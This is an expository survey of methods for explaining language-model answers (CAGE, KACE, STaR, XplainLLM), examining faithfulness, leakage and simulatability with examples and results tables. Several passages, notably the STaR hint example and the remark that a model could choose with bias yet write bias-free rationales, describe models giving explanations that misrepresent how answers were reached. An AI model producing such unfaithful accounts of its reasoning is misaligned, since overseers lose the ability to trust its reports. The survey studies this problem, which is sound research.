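# Trustworthy explanation of language model outputs: explanation-first, contrastive and self-checking methods, and their limits

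## What a trustworthy explanation would have to do

A free-text explanation is a passage in which a language model gives reasons for its answer in ordinary language. It is easier to read than a list of influential words or a map of a network's internal activity, but the way a model produces it does not ensure that the stated reasons are the ones behind the answer. Three methods from 2019 to 2022 changed how models produce explanations. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced CAGE, in which one model writes an explanation before another chooses the answer. In *KACE*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2021) generated explanations of why the answer is one thing and not another. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on its own rationales (the reasoning it writes before an answer), using those that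 ended in the correct answer. In *XplainLLM*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a fourth method, which draws explanations from a knowledge graph (a database of concepts joined by labelled relations), and judged that the earlier three fail to capture how language models reason.

Zelikman and colleagues used STaR to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. One question they gave it was "The king needed to feel safe, where did he go?" The options were castle, throne room, deck of cards, fort and court. The model chose castle and wrote that the answer must be a place where the king can feel safe, and that castles are places where kings feel safe. Castle is correct, and the reasoning sounds sensible.

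For that explanation to be true of the model as well as of castles, GPT-J must have chosen its answer because of the link between castles and safety. It may instead have chosen "castle" because the word often appears near "king" in text. A model that picked the option most closely associated with "king" would choose "castle" whatever the king wanted. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics such as similarity of meaning get about 30% of the questions in this dataset right without any reasoning, compared with 20% for guessing. The explanation also gives no reason to reject the fort, which people build for safety too.

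Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg (2020), as quoted by Zelikman and colleagues, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents "the reasoning process behind the model's prediction." A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) makes the same distinction between faithfulness to the model's decision process and plausibility to human readers. If GPT-J went by word association, its explanation about castles and safety is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would be something like "castle often appears near king", which few readers would accept as a reason for a frightened king to go to a castle.

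Sometimes the text itself shows a gap between a model's explanation and how it reached its answer. In some of their training runs, Zelikman and colleagues included examples with a hint that gave the correct answer. One question asked where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that the airport is a place where people can wait for flights, but then answered "train station", which was the correct option in the dataset. The researchers think the model had learned that the final answer always matched the hint. If so, the faithful explanation was that the hint pointed to "train station", and the sentence about airports played no part in the answer. If the model had written about trains instead, the text would not have revealed the shortcut.

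Neither property depends on the answer being right. A model can produce a wrong answer along with an accurate explanation of how it got there, and that explanation would be more useful than a convincing story to someone looking for the fault.

### Explaining before the answer or after it

The order in which a system produces its explanation and its answer limits what the explanation can be. An explain-then-predict system produces the explanation first and uses it as input for choosing the answer. A predict-then-explain system chooses the answer first, and the explanation then has to fit it. Rajani and colleagues, who took this distinction from 2018 work by Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues, tried both orders, calling explain-then-predict "reasoning" and predict-then-explain "rationalization".

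An explanation written after the answer cannot have affected it, so it can be faithful only as a report of how the answer was reached. The model also produces it with the conclusion already fixed. A model given the answer "castle" can write a sentence supporting it, and could do the same for "fort". For this reason, Rajani and colleagues do not count such text as commonsense reasoning, though they think it still makes a model more accessible to its users. A late explanation might be accurate, but its position after the answer gives no reason to think so.

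An explanation can misrepresent how a model chose its answer even when the model writes the explanation first, though this order looks safer. Zelikman and colleagues point out that their model outscored the same model trained to give answers alone, which suggests that writing a rationale first improves answers on average. That does not show that any particular rationale can be trusted. They also say one can easily imagine a model that settles on an answer at once and then generates a rationale to justify it. Such a model could choose in a biased way and still write rationales free of any bias. They call it "difficult, if not impossible" to ensure that the rationales reflect the model's internal processing.

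When one model writes the explanation and another chooses the answer, the explanation can also fail to have the effect the first model was trained to produce. Rajani and colleagues give the example of a question about where to store spare linens near your socks. The language model wrote that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens. The classifier received that sentence as input but did not choose "dresser drawers", the correct option. The reason a reader would take from the explanation was therefore not what led the classifier to its answer.

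It is also not enough for an explanation to influence the answer. An explanation can do that simply by naming the answer, which lets a reader or classifier recover it without following any reasoning. This problem is known as leakage. Zelikman and colleagues include an example among the failures they collected. Asked where, other than school or text, one can gain knowledge, the model restated the question and added that the answer is "meeting". Such text may well determine which option the model chooses next, but it gives no reason for that choice.

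A reader also cannot tell from the wording whether an explanation came before or after the answer. When Rajani and colleagues compared the explanations their language model wrote in each order, the pairs were often identical, or differed only in word order or in which option they mentioned.

A more recent experiment does find a large difference between the two orders, though on another measure. Hong and Roth tested simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict what the model will do on other inputs. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one passage. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, saw the target model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, once without the explanation and once with it. Explanations written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions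 by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18.4 to 24.0 points.

That result does not establish a gap in faithfulness. Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama-3-8B's reasoning added 24.0 points when the predictor was predicting Llama's own answers and 18.2 on average when it was predicting the other models' answers. Most of the reasoning's value therefore seems to come from information about the passage that any competent model would use, and only a smaller part from anything particular to Llama. Besides the difference in order, one prompt asked for a concise justification and the other for step-by-step reasoning, so some of the advantage may come from the extra detail.

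### Two tasks

Most of the evidence on CAGE, KACE, STaR and XplainLLM comes from two kinds of question.

CommonsenseQA, the source of the king and Billy examples, is a set of everyday multiple-choice questions built on ConceptNet, a knowledge graph with over a million concepts. Each question starts from a source concept and several other concepts that all have the same relation to it. Crowdworkers wrote a question that mentions the source and singles out one of the others. Two extra wrong answers bring the options to five. Zelikman and colleagues report that the dataset has 12,247 questions, 9,741 of them for training, and that people answer 89% correctly. Rajani and colleagues ran experiments on both this version and an earlier one with only three options per question. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, because random guessing scores 33% on the old version and 20% on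 the new.

Some of the questions contain typos, and others have more than one defensible answer. Most people would place Billy at the airport, for example, but a reasonable explanation for that answer would count as leading to an error.

In natural language inference, the other task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). In an example from KACE, by Chen and colleagues, the premise describes a woman and a small child sculpting in clay, and the hypothesis describes a man and a woman painting on canvas, so the label is contradiction. The same premise would entail "Two people are working with clay" and leave "The woman is the child's mother" open. The standard dataset, SNLI, has about 550,000 such pairs for training and 10,000 each for development and testing, spread evenly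 over the three labels. Because the labels are fixed, the question "why this answer and not another?" always has the same two alternatives, whereas in CommonsenseQA the alternatives change with every question.

Rajani and colleagues collected human-written explanations for CommonsenseQA, and Camburu and colleagues did the same for SNLI. For the clay pair, one annotator wrote that a young child is not a man and that sculpting in clay is a different type of art from painting on canvas. People wrote these explanations to justify the correct answer, not to explain a model's decision. A model trained on them learns what a convincing explanation looks like, but they teach it nothing about why it answers as it does.

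### The verdict of 2024

XplainLLM is a dataset of 24,204 explanations of answers that two language models gave to CommonsenseQA questions. Zichen Chen and colleagues presented it at EMNLP 2024, a language processing conference. Their review of earlier work lists three attempts to explain a model "in a trustworthy way". They credit CAGE with an "explainable factor" that lowers the risk of unreasonable explanations, KACE (by Qianglong Chen and colleagues) with "why and why-not counterfactual explanations" that draw on external knowledge, and STaR with a "self-checker mechanism" meant to secure trusted rationales. They then judge, in a single sentence, that these methods "fail to accurately capture the core reasoning of LLMs".

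The labels are paraphrases by Chen and colleagues, and none of them is a term that the original papers use for their own method. "Explainable factor" does not occur in the CAGE paper. The KACE paper calls its output contrastive explanations, and its appendix distinguishes these from counterfactual examples, which are edited inputs that change the model's answer. "Self-checker" fits worst. The STaR paper does not use the word, and Zelikman and colleagues list among their contributions that the method works "without needing to check new rationales' correctness". They compare the final answer, not the rationale, with the known truth. The XplainLLM bibliography lists the CAGE paper twice, as Rajani et al. 2019a and 2019b, and Chen and colleagues cite one entry for the method and the other for its dataset.

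Chen and colleagues do not support this judgement with an experiment. In their main evaluation, they collect ratings of their own explanations and compare five language models with and without XplainLLM's help. They do not run CAGE, KACE or STaR. They cite a study by Turpin and colleagues for a similar complaint about step-by-step rationales, a group in which they also place STaR, but they cite nothing for the sentence about the three methods. They also do not define "core reasoning" there. The nearest established idea is faithfulness. If that is what they mean, the sentence could be saying either that nobody has shown these explanations to be faithful, or that they are unfaithful. Zelikman and colleagues had already conceded something close to the first, weaker claim about their own method, STaR, adding that explainability was not their main aim. The second, stronger claim needs evidence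 about each method.

Faithfulness needs separate evidence for each method because the methods have so little in common. They differ in who writes the explanation, what the writer sees, whether the explanation affects the answer, and what the researchers measured. A separate writer can't directly observe what happened inside the model that answered. A writer who sees the answer can fit reasons to it. If the explanation has no effect on the answer, it can at best be an accurate report of how the model reached it. Researchers have counted correct answers, asked people for ratings and tested predictions of a model's behaviour, but an explanation can be unfaithful despite a good result on any of these.

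In the example of the king and his castle, GPT-J wrote the explanation itself, given the question and the five options but not the correct answer. The explanation came before the answer, so it could have affected the answer, but nobody tested whether it did. Zelikman and colleagues had crowdworkers rank such explanations by how well they justified the correct answer, which measures plausibility.

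## CAGE: writing the explanation before the answer

GPT-J both wrote the explanation about castles and chose the answer, but CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations) uses a separate model for each task. Rajani and colleagues trained the language model GPT to write a one-sentence explanation for each question and BERT to choose the answer. When Zichen Chen and colleagues credited CAGE with an "explainable factor", they probably meant GPT's sentence, because no other part of the method explains anything.

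### Where the explanations came from

Rajani and colleagues trained GPT on human explanations they had collected, a dataset called Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E). They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each question, one worker saw the question, the options and the correct answer, with the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" was the dataset's correct answer, since no model had made a prediction. The worker highlighted the words in the question that supported the answer and then wrote a short explanation. CoS-E covers 7,610 training and 950 development questions from the three-option version of CommonsenseQA (version 1.0), and 9,741 training and 1,221 development questions from the five-option version (1.11).

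One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The worker wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

Workers had to highlight at least one word and write at least four words before they could move on. The web page also blocked explanations that only copied part of the question or an option. Afterwards, the researchers deleted formulaic explanations, such as those saying that the answer is the only correct option, and collected new ones. Only one worker explained each question, so the researchers could not compare different explanations of the same question. They concede that many explanations remained noisy but judged them good enough for training a language model.

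### Two models in sequence

GPT received a prompt of this form, where q is the question and c0, c1 and c2 are the options:

*q, c0, c1, or c2? commonsense says*

It then learned to continue with the human explanation. The training objective is the usual one for a language model, which is to make each next token (a word or piece of a word) as probable as possible given the tokens before it. Rajani and colleagues maximized

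Σᵢ log P(eᵢ | eᵢ₋ₖ, …, eᵢ₋₁, C; Θ)

where eᵢ is the i-th token of the human explanation, C is the prompt, Θ stands for GPT's parameters, and k is the number of earlier tokens GPT can take into account. They made k large enough to cover the whole explanation. GPT never receives the correct answer as input, although many of the sentences it learns to reproduce contain it.

After this training, GPT generated an explanation of up to 20 tokens for every question in the training and development sets. BERT processed each option separately, taking as input the question, GPT's explanation and that option, with a separator between them. The explanation was the same for every option, so BERT had to learn which option the explanation supported.

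For comparison, the researchers also ran the reverse order, with a prompt that included the answer, a:

*q, c0, c1, or c2? a because*

They report that this version beat the previous best result by 6 percentage points, compared with 10 for the main version.

### A gain that disappeared with five options

The table shows the percentage of questions that BERT answered correctly in each setup. In the middle row, BERT's training data included human explanations, but its test data did not.

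| | Version 1.0, development set | Version 1.0, test set | Version 1.11, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without explanations | 63.8 | – | 56.7 |
| BERT with human explanations in training only | 65.5 | 60.2 | 58.2 |
| CAGE | 72.6 | 64.7 | 55.7 |

The previous best test score on version 1.0 was 54.8%, from a GPT model in the CommonsenseQA paper, while people scored 95.3%. CAGE beat that model by 10 points, partly because it used BERT instead of GPT. Rajani and colleagues give no test score for BERT alone on version 1.0, so the fairer comparison is on the development set, where CAGE scored 8.8 points higher than BERT alone.

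On version 1.11, CAGE did slightly worse than BERT alone. Rajani and colleagues went through its errors and found no obvious problem with GPT's sentences. As with the linens in the dresser drawer, the explanation often contained the correct option but BERT chose another. Asked about the main purpose of a bath, GPT wrote that the only purpose is to clean yourself, and BERT did not choose "cleanness". In another case, GPT's sentence did not help. Asked where one finds the most leaves, GPT named a garden, which was not among the options.

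BERT also had trouble with options close in meaning, such as "forest" and "compost pile", though it often got the same questions right when it had only three options. The researchers suggest that adding an explanation to BERT's input may not be enough, and that BERT may need more explicit guidance towards the relevant part.

Without retraining, GPT also wrote explanations for two other multiple-choice tasks, predicting what happens next in a video and choosing the right ending to a short story. With these explanations, BERT's accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the first task and 0.3 points on the second. For a story about a man who makes his own pickles, GPT wrote that pickles are the only thing that can be found in a jar.

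### Flaws in the human explanations

GPT's trouble on version 1.11 may come partly from the explanations it learned from. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of explanation datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) list errors in that version of CoS-E. The sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" appears 529 times and "health complications" 134 times, which they attribute to workers copying and pasting. Variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear 522 times. They also quote examples from Narang and colleagues (2020). In one, the question asks what a little girl thought boys had, the answer is "cooties", and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed".

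In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that about 20% of explanations belong to a small set of unrelated duplicates, so they used version 1.0 in their experiments. Version 1.0 has flaws too. For the question "When are people buying products more?", they show a human explanation that is just "being able to use", copied word for word from one of the wrong options. The web page was supposed to block such copying.

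The move to version 1.11 therefore changed both the number of answer options and the quality of the training text, and Rajani and colleagues' results do not separate the effects of these changes. Poor explanations cannot be the only cause, however, because BERT still gained 1.5 points when trained on human explanations from the same flawed version.

Even without the duplicates, CoS-E's explanations would provide little new information. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports that 88.45% of the explanations in the version 1.11 development set added no background knowledge, based on one researcher's sorting by hand. Many only joined the question to the correct answer.

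Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, built a replacement called ECQA, with about 11,000 questions. Annotators wrote facts for or against each answer option, and the final explanation combines these into a passage on why each option is right or wrong. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) cites a study in which people preferred ECQA's explanations to those in CoS-E. *ACORN* (2024), a study of how to evaluate explanations, calls CoS-E "notoriously uninformative to humans".

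*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* shows that every ECQA explanation begins with the correct option, so a model can find the answer from its position alone. Shuffling the sentences would fix this, but ECQA's explanations, like those in CoS-E, would still justify a known answer rather than describe how a model reached one.

### How much the explanations give away

Rajani and colleagues found that 58% of the version 1.0 explanations contain the correct answer. BERT scored 89.8% when it was given the human explanations at test time as well as in training, and still scored 84.5% when it was given only the explanation and the options, without the question. The researchers call this comparison unfair because the workers who wrote the explanations knew the correct answer, and they use it only to show how much a perfect explanation could help.

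The 84.5% also shows how serious leakage is in this dataset. If BERT picked the correct option whenever the explanation named it, and otherwise guessed among the three options, it would score 72%. Its actual score is higher, so it must also have used less direct clues. "A good time", for example, points to "have fun" without using either word.

Rajani and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that explanations help only by naming the answer. They used only the 23% of explanations that share no word with any answer option, and BERT scored 67.6% with these, compared with 63.8% without explanations. This suggests the explanations contain more than the answer's name. However, the hamburger explanation would also pass this filter, even though it reveals the answer by paraphrasing it.

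People did much worse than BERT at recovering the answer. Given only a human explanation and the options, Mechanical Turk workers chose the same answer as the explanation's writer 52% of the time. With GPT's explanations, they matched the model's answer 42% of the time. BERT had trained on thousands of CoS-E explanations, so it could learn how their writers tend to phrase a sentence about the right option, while the workers in this test had no such practice. If BERT's advantage came from habits of phrasing, it was using different information from the explanations than a human reader would.

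GPT's own explanations mentioned at least one answer option 43% of the time. Rajani and colleagues write that 21% of these contained the option BERT chose, and conclude that CAGE does more than point to the answer. But in the other 79%, BERT chose an option that GPT had not mentioned. If the 21% instead refers to all explanations, BERT did so in about half of those that mentioned an option. A reader who took GPT's explanation as BERT's reason would often have expected a different answer from the one BERT gave.

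Hase and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer in ways other than giving the answer away. As the observer, they trained another language model, T5 with 220 million parameters, to predict the answers of the model under study. During training they sometimes hid the question and sometimes the explanation, so that the observer could work from either alone. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer predicts the answer correctly from the explanation alone. By this test, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leak, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI, which Camburu and colleagues collected for SNLI.

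For each question, the researchers then compared the observer's prediction from the question and explanation together with its prediction from the question alone. They averaged the difference separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and took the mean of the two averages:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. LAS₀ is the average gain in the observer's accuracy from non-leaking explanations, and LAS₁ is the average gain from leaking ones. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy on their questions from 75% to 95%, while the other 20 lower it from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy rises by 14 points, but LAS is only 5, the mean of +20 and −10, because it weights the two groups equally regardless of their size.

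Hase and colleagues rebuilt CAGE's design with two T5 models and tested it on version 1.0. Its explanations scored 3.76, compared with 14.73 for human explanations. In two more training runs with different random starting points, its explanations scored 1.82 and 2.46, while human explanations stayed around 15. The rebuilt CAGE tended to reveal the answer on questions where the observer could already guess it.

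The best-scoring design, at 10.32, generated an explanation for each option, taking that option as the answer, and then used a classifier to compare the explanations. Text written to fit an answer helps an observer predict that answer, so a high LAS score cannot show that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. CAGE's low score does show that its explanations added little to what the observer could already predict about the model's answers from the question.

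Hase and colleagues checked the automatic observer by doing its task themselves on 600 examples. They agreed with it fairly well on which explanations leak (a rank correlation of 0.53) but less well on whether an explanation had helped (0.29), so small differences in LAS deserve caution. They also asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate explanations on a five-point scale. The best predictor of a high rating was the observer's ability to tell the answer from the explanation alone, so people may prefer explanations that leak. LAS had no clear relation to the ratings.

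Their rebuilt CAGE also failed to reproduce the gain in accuracy. It answered 66.74% of the development questions correctly, compared with 68.84% for T5 without explanations. With GPT-2 and BERT, a pair closer to the original, it scored 63.16%, compared with 67.89% without explanations. The margins of error, about 3 points on each score, overlap in both cases, so the results do not prove that the explanations lowered accuracy, but they cast doubt on the 8.8-point gain that Rajani and colleagues reported.

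### What BERT does with the explanation

If the 8.8-point gain is real, the number of correct answers still can't show what caused it. BERT might have used the reasoning in GPT's sentences, or it might have picked an option that resembled something in the sentence. GPT's text could also have helped by giving BERT a second guess at the answer. To write that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens, GPT must already have selected the dresser drawer, and BERT would benefit from that guess even if the rest of the sentence were nonsense.

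Training with human explanations can raise BERT's accuracy even when it has none to read at test time. BERT trained this way scored 65.5% on the development set. The explanations changed what BERT learned, but none of them gave a reason for any particular answer on that set.

The best defence of CAGE is that BERT receives GPT's sentence before it answers, so anyone can change the sentence and see whether BERT changes its answer. In a small test of this kind, Rajani and colleagues replaced the explanations for 50 questions with misleading ones. Accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% that BERT scored without explanations. One question asked what buying products can lead to when a couple has financial problems. The correct answer was "disagreements", and the misleading explanation was "buying more will alleviate stress".

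That sentence names none of the options, so matching names probably does not explain the whole drop. But the test used CoS-E explanations instead of GPT's, and the researchers do not make clear whether BERT had also trained on the misleading ones. The original explanation for the couple's question was "being able to use", the same wrong option that Hase and colleagues found in place of an explanation elsewhere. The test is good evidence that explanations can affect BERT's answers, but it does not show which of BERT's 950 answers on the development set depended on GPT's sentence, because BERT also receives the question and can answer from that alone.

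One way to remove this uncertainty is to hide the question from the second model. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, built such a pipeline from two T5 models. The second model received only the options and the explanation, so it could learn about the question only from the explanation. It answered 53.47% of the version 1.0 questions correctly, while T5 without explanations scored 69.16%. On version 1.11, the figures were 45.45% and 61.75%.

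Bad explanations caused much of this loss, but hiding the question lowers accuracy even when the explanations are good. Given human explanations, the second model scored 84.84% without the question, and a model that also saw the question scored 90.42%. These figures are close to the 84.5% and 89.8% that Rajani and colleagues got with BERT. The explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" was written to accompany a question and loses some of its meaning without it. CAGE avoids this problem by showing BERT the question, but then a reader can't be sure that BERT based its answer on the explanation.

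Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave generated explanations to a model trained on questions with human explanations. On version 1.0, it scored 12.11 points lower than a model that read no explanations. The human explanations had usually given away the correct answer, and the model apparently relied on GPT-style guesses in the same way. CAGE's BERT trained on generated explanations, so it had a chance to learn how much to rely on them.

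Because the pipeline lost so much accuracy, Wiegreffe and colleagues used a single T5 model that produces both the answer and the explanation. It scored 64.84% on version 1.0, well above the pipeline but below T5 without explanations. They then looked for signs that the answer and explanation depend on the same things inside the model.

In one experiment, researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. With moderate noise, the model still answered the hamburger question with "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation. With more noise, it produced no usable answer and wrote "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the dataset, answers and explanations broke down at similar noise levels. In another experiment, they masked the words that mattered most to the answer and retrained the model. This hurt its explanations more than masking random words did. Masking the words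 that mattered most to the explanation also hurt the answers.

Wiegreffe and colleagues present these results as a necessary condition for faithfulness, not as proof of it. An answer and an explanation might both depend on the word "hamburger" for different reasons. The connection is weaker in CAGE because GPT and BERT share no parameters. BERT's answer can be linked to GPT's explanation only through the text of the explanation and the question both models read.

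### Learning to explain by imitation

GPT is trained to reproduce what people wrote. Its training objective has no term for what BERT does, and its training finished before BERT answered anything. If the researchers replaced BERT with a classifier that picked options at random, GPT would write the same explanations. GPT's explanation can accurately describe BERT's reasons only if BERT uses it in the way its content suggests.

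Rajani and colleagues chose among versions of GPT partly by BLEU, a score for how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. The best version scored 4.1 out of 100, which they took as a sign that people and language models explain things in very different ways. Hase and colleagues object that BLEU measures the wrong thing, because if the correct answer is A and a model chooses B, an explanation that supports A will score higher than one that gives the model's reasons for B. They also found no correlation between BLEU and LAS.

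Later work on training models with human explanations has kept much the same target. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained about 700 versions of two open models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, on either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. The models gave a label, then an explanation. Yang and colleagues tested them on 19 other datasets covering natural language inference, fact-checking and the detection of false statements in summaries.

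The models did about as well on the new datasets after training on at most 128 examples per label as after training on a full dataset. More data could make the explanations worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated an OLMo model's explanations at 0.643 after training on 128 e-SNLI examples per label, and at 0.408 after training on all of e-SNLI. The choice of dataset mattered more than the method for selecting examples from it. Training on e-FEVER generally led to more accurate labels, and training on e-SNLI to higher-scoring explanations.

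If a few hundred examples are enough, the models probably learn the form of an explanation from them and draw the content from what they already know. That would account for how easily explanations carry over to new tasks, but it is no reason to think that a model has learned to describe how it produces its answers.

The ratings cannot settle this either. In the human study, 468 workers judged how well 1,560 explanations justified the correct label, all from cases where the model had chosen that label. For the full comparison, the researchers used an automatic score that correlated with the human ratings at 0.48. They report that models with more accurate labels also tended to produce better explanations. But they always calculated the score against the correct label, even when the model had chosen another, so a model that chose the wrong label would lose points for giving its true reasons.

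## KACE: explaining why one answer and not another

GPT-J's explanation that kings feel safe in castles gave no reason to reject the fort. CAGE had the same problem, because GPT wrote one sentence per question and that sentence didn't have to rule out the other options. KACE explains why the label is A and adds a sentence on why it is not B.

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) describes why people usually explain an event by comparing it with an alternative. Suppose a company hires Person X. X's application is one cause, but it doesn't explain why the company hired X instead of turning X down, since the company could have done neither without it. Similarly, a degree that both X and Y hold doesn't explain why the company hired X instead of Y. The researchers call the outcome the fact and the alternative the foil, and the choice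 of foil determines which causes are worth mentioning.

Naming the alternative also makes an explanation easier to test. If a classifier chose "contradiction" and not "neutral" because of one phrase, changing that phrase should move it towards "neutral". Anyone can confirm a counterfactual example by running the classifier on the edited input. A contrastive explanation is harder to confirm because it is a claim about the classifier's reasons, and it can be false even when the answer is right. KACE builds contrastive explanations from counterfactual examples because Qianglong Chen and colleagues think users would find the edited inputs hard to interpret without an explanation.

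### From key phrases to explanations

KACE works on natural language inference and starts by marking key phrases in the premise and hypothesis. A version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, classifies each token as "key" or "background". Its input includes a label, and Chen and colleagues trained it on the words that e-SNLI's annotators highlighted when they justified the correct label. They took this design from *LIREx* (Zhao and Vydiswaran, 2020), which marked phrases only in the hypothesis.

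KACE then replaces key phrases with broader or narrower terms from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. A classifier, f, trained on the original SNLI pairs, labels each edited pair. KACE keeps the edits that f assigns to the alternative label and chooses among them by minimizing a loss with three parts:

L = Lvalid + λ₁Ldist + λ₂Ldiv

Lvalid = Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y′)

Ldist = Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x)

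Ldiv = −(1/k) Σᵢ Σⱼ₌ᵢ..ₖ dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here x is the original pair, c₁ to cₖ are the edited versions, and y′ is the alternative label. The first part is low when f assigns the edits to y′ with confidence. The second is low when the edits stay close to the original, measured over the key phrases. The third is subtracted, so the total is lower when the edits differ from one another. The weights for closeness and diversity are λ₁ and λ₂. Diversity applies to the whole set of edits, although KACE passes on only one edit for each alternative label.

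Next, KACE looks up the key phrases in ConceptNet and the Cambridge Dictionary. It joins the facts and definitions it finds to the original pair, the edited pair and a label. Two kinds of GPT-2 model generate explanations from this input. The "why A" models were trained on the explanations in e-SNLI and follow NILE (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020), which uses a separate GPT-2 model for each label. For the "why not B" model, Chen and colleagues collected "some contrastive explanations annotated by human", but they did not report how many or how the annotators produced them.

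### What the clay example rules out

In the main example, the clay pair, the hypothesis "A man and woman painting on canvas" contradicts the premise. KACE marks "young child", "making sculptures" and "clay" in the premise, and "man", "painting" and "canvas" in the hypothesis. To get a neutral pair, it changes the hypothesis to "A child and a woman make something." It retrieves facts from ConceptNet, which are that sculpture is a type of art and that people use clay to make sculpture and canvas for art or for painting on.

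The resulting explanation for the label "contradiction" is that making sculptures out of clay is different from painting on canvas. The explanation for why the label is not "neutral" is "Making sculptures out of clay is a type of art."

The second sentence does not rule out "neutral". To do that, it would have to show that the premise makes the hypothesis either true or false. Knowing that sculpture is art doesn't help determine whether the people are painting. If anything, it makes the premise and hypothesis look more compatible, because painting is also art. The first sentence is a better reason against "neutral". If the two activities are different and the people are doing only one of them, the hypothesis is false, which rules out both "neutral" and "entailment". With these three labels, a good enough reason for "contradiction" also explains why the other two are wrong.

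The edited hypothesis has problems too. It keeps only "a", "and" and "woman" from the original seven words, and none of the three marked phrases. "Child" is neither a broader nor a narrower term for "man". The edit changes both a person and the activity, so it cannot show which change affected the classifier's prediction. Testing "A child and woman painting on canvas" and "A man and woman make something" separately would have been more informative.

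The edited pair isn't neutral either. A woman and child who are making sculptures are making something, so the premise entails the new hypothesis. If f labelled the pair neutral, f made a mistake that someone studying f would want to know about. But KACE passes the pair to GPT-2 as a sound example of "neutral". The validity term in the loss checks only that f gives the desired label, not that the label is correct.

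KACE's two sentences together cover less than the annotator's explanation in e-SNLI, which included both the people and the activity. They leave out the child and the man, even though the edit replaced one with the other.

### Ratings and accuracy

Chen and colleagues had two annotators judge whether the explanations for 100 test pairs gave enough essential information for the predicted label. KACE scored 90.5%, LIREx 88.5% and NILE 81.5%. If each judgement was a yes or a no, KACE received 181 favourable judgements out of 200 and LIREx received 177. The researchers report neither the agreement between the annotators nor a significance test.

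They also tested whether explanations help a classifier by giving BERT-large the explanation together with the premise and hypothesis. The table gives BERT-large's accuracy on SNLI, in percent, with the full method and with parts of it removed.

| BERT-large | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| With KACE's explanations | 91.5 | 91.9 |
| KACE without key phrases | 91.0 | 91.5 |
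| KACE without counterfactual examples | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| KACE without external knowledge | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| With human explanations | 91.6 | 92.2 |

The 0.8-point gain on the test set amounts to about 80 more correct answers out of 10,000. The gain on the development set is only 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so chance could account for much of either gain.

Counterfactual examples, which are supposed to supply the contrast, contribute the least. Removing them lowers the score by 0.3 points on the test set and 0.1 on the development set. Removing the facts and definitions lowers the test score by 0.6 points, and on the development set BERT does slightly worse with the remaining explanations than with none. If these small differences are meaningful, KACE helps BERT mainly by supplying background knowledge.

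The comparison with earlier systems is weaker than the text of the KACE paper suggests. The gain over NILE is 0.6 points in the abstract but 0.4 in the results (91.9% against 91.5%). KACE's best score, 92.1% with RoBERTa-large, only equals that of CA-MTL, which uses no explanations. The results include no score for RoBERTa-large alone, so they do not show how much of the 92.1% comes from the explanations.

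The LIREx figure is more misleading. Chen and colleagues compare KACE with "LIREx-base" (91.6%), which they list among the systems that generate explanations. But Zhao and Vydiswaran use that name for a baseline that receives only the premise and hypothesis. Their full system, which does use explanations, scored 91.87%, 0.32 points above the baseline. That is almost the same as the 91.9% KACE scored with BERT-large, and Zhao and Vydiswaran describe their classifier as RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model.

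### Which label does the writer receive?

The KACE paper is ambiguous about whose answer the explanation is for. In the formal definition, A is the class the trained model predicted, but in the caption to the method diagram, A is the annotated label, which people chose as correct. The difference hardly matters during training, because the writer needs correct labels to learn from human explanations. It matters a great deal at test time, and Chen and colleagues do not state which label they used then.

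If GPT-2 received the annotated label, its explanations would justify the correct answer even when the classifier had chosen another. They would also reveal the correct answer to BERT, making the accuracy figures meaningless. The modest score of 91.9% suggests this did not happen, because human explanations in e-SNLI nearly always leak the label by Hase and colleagues' test, and models trained on them would probably often do the same.

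If GPT-2 received a predicted label instead, BERT saw text that pointed to another model's guess. Such a guess can raise accuracy even if the reasons given for it are worthless, as with CAGE. The explanation would also explain f's answer, not the one BERT gave after reading it.

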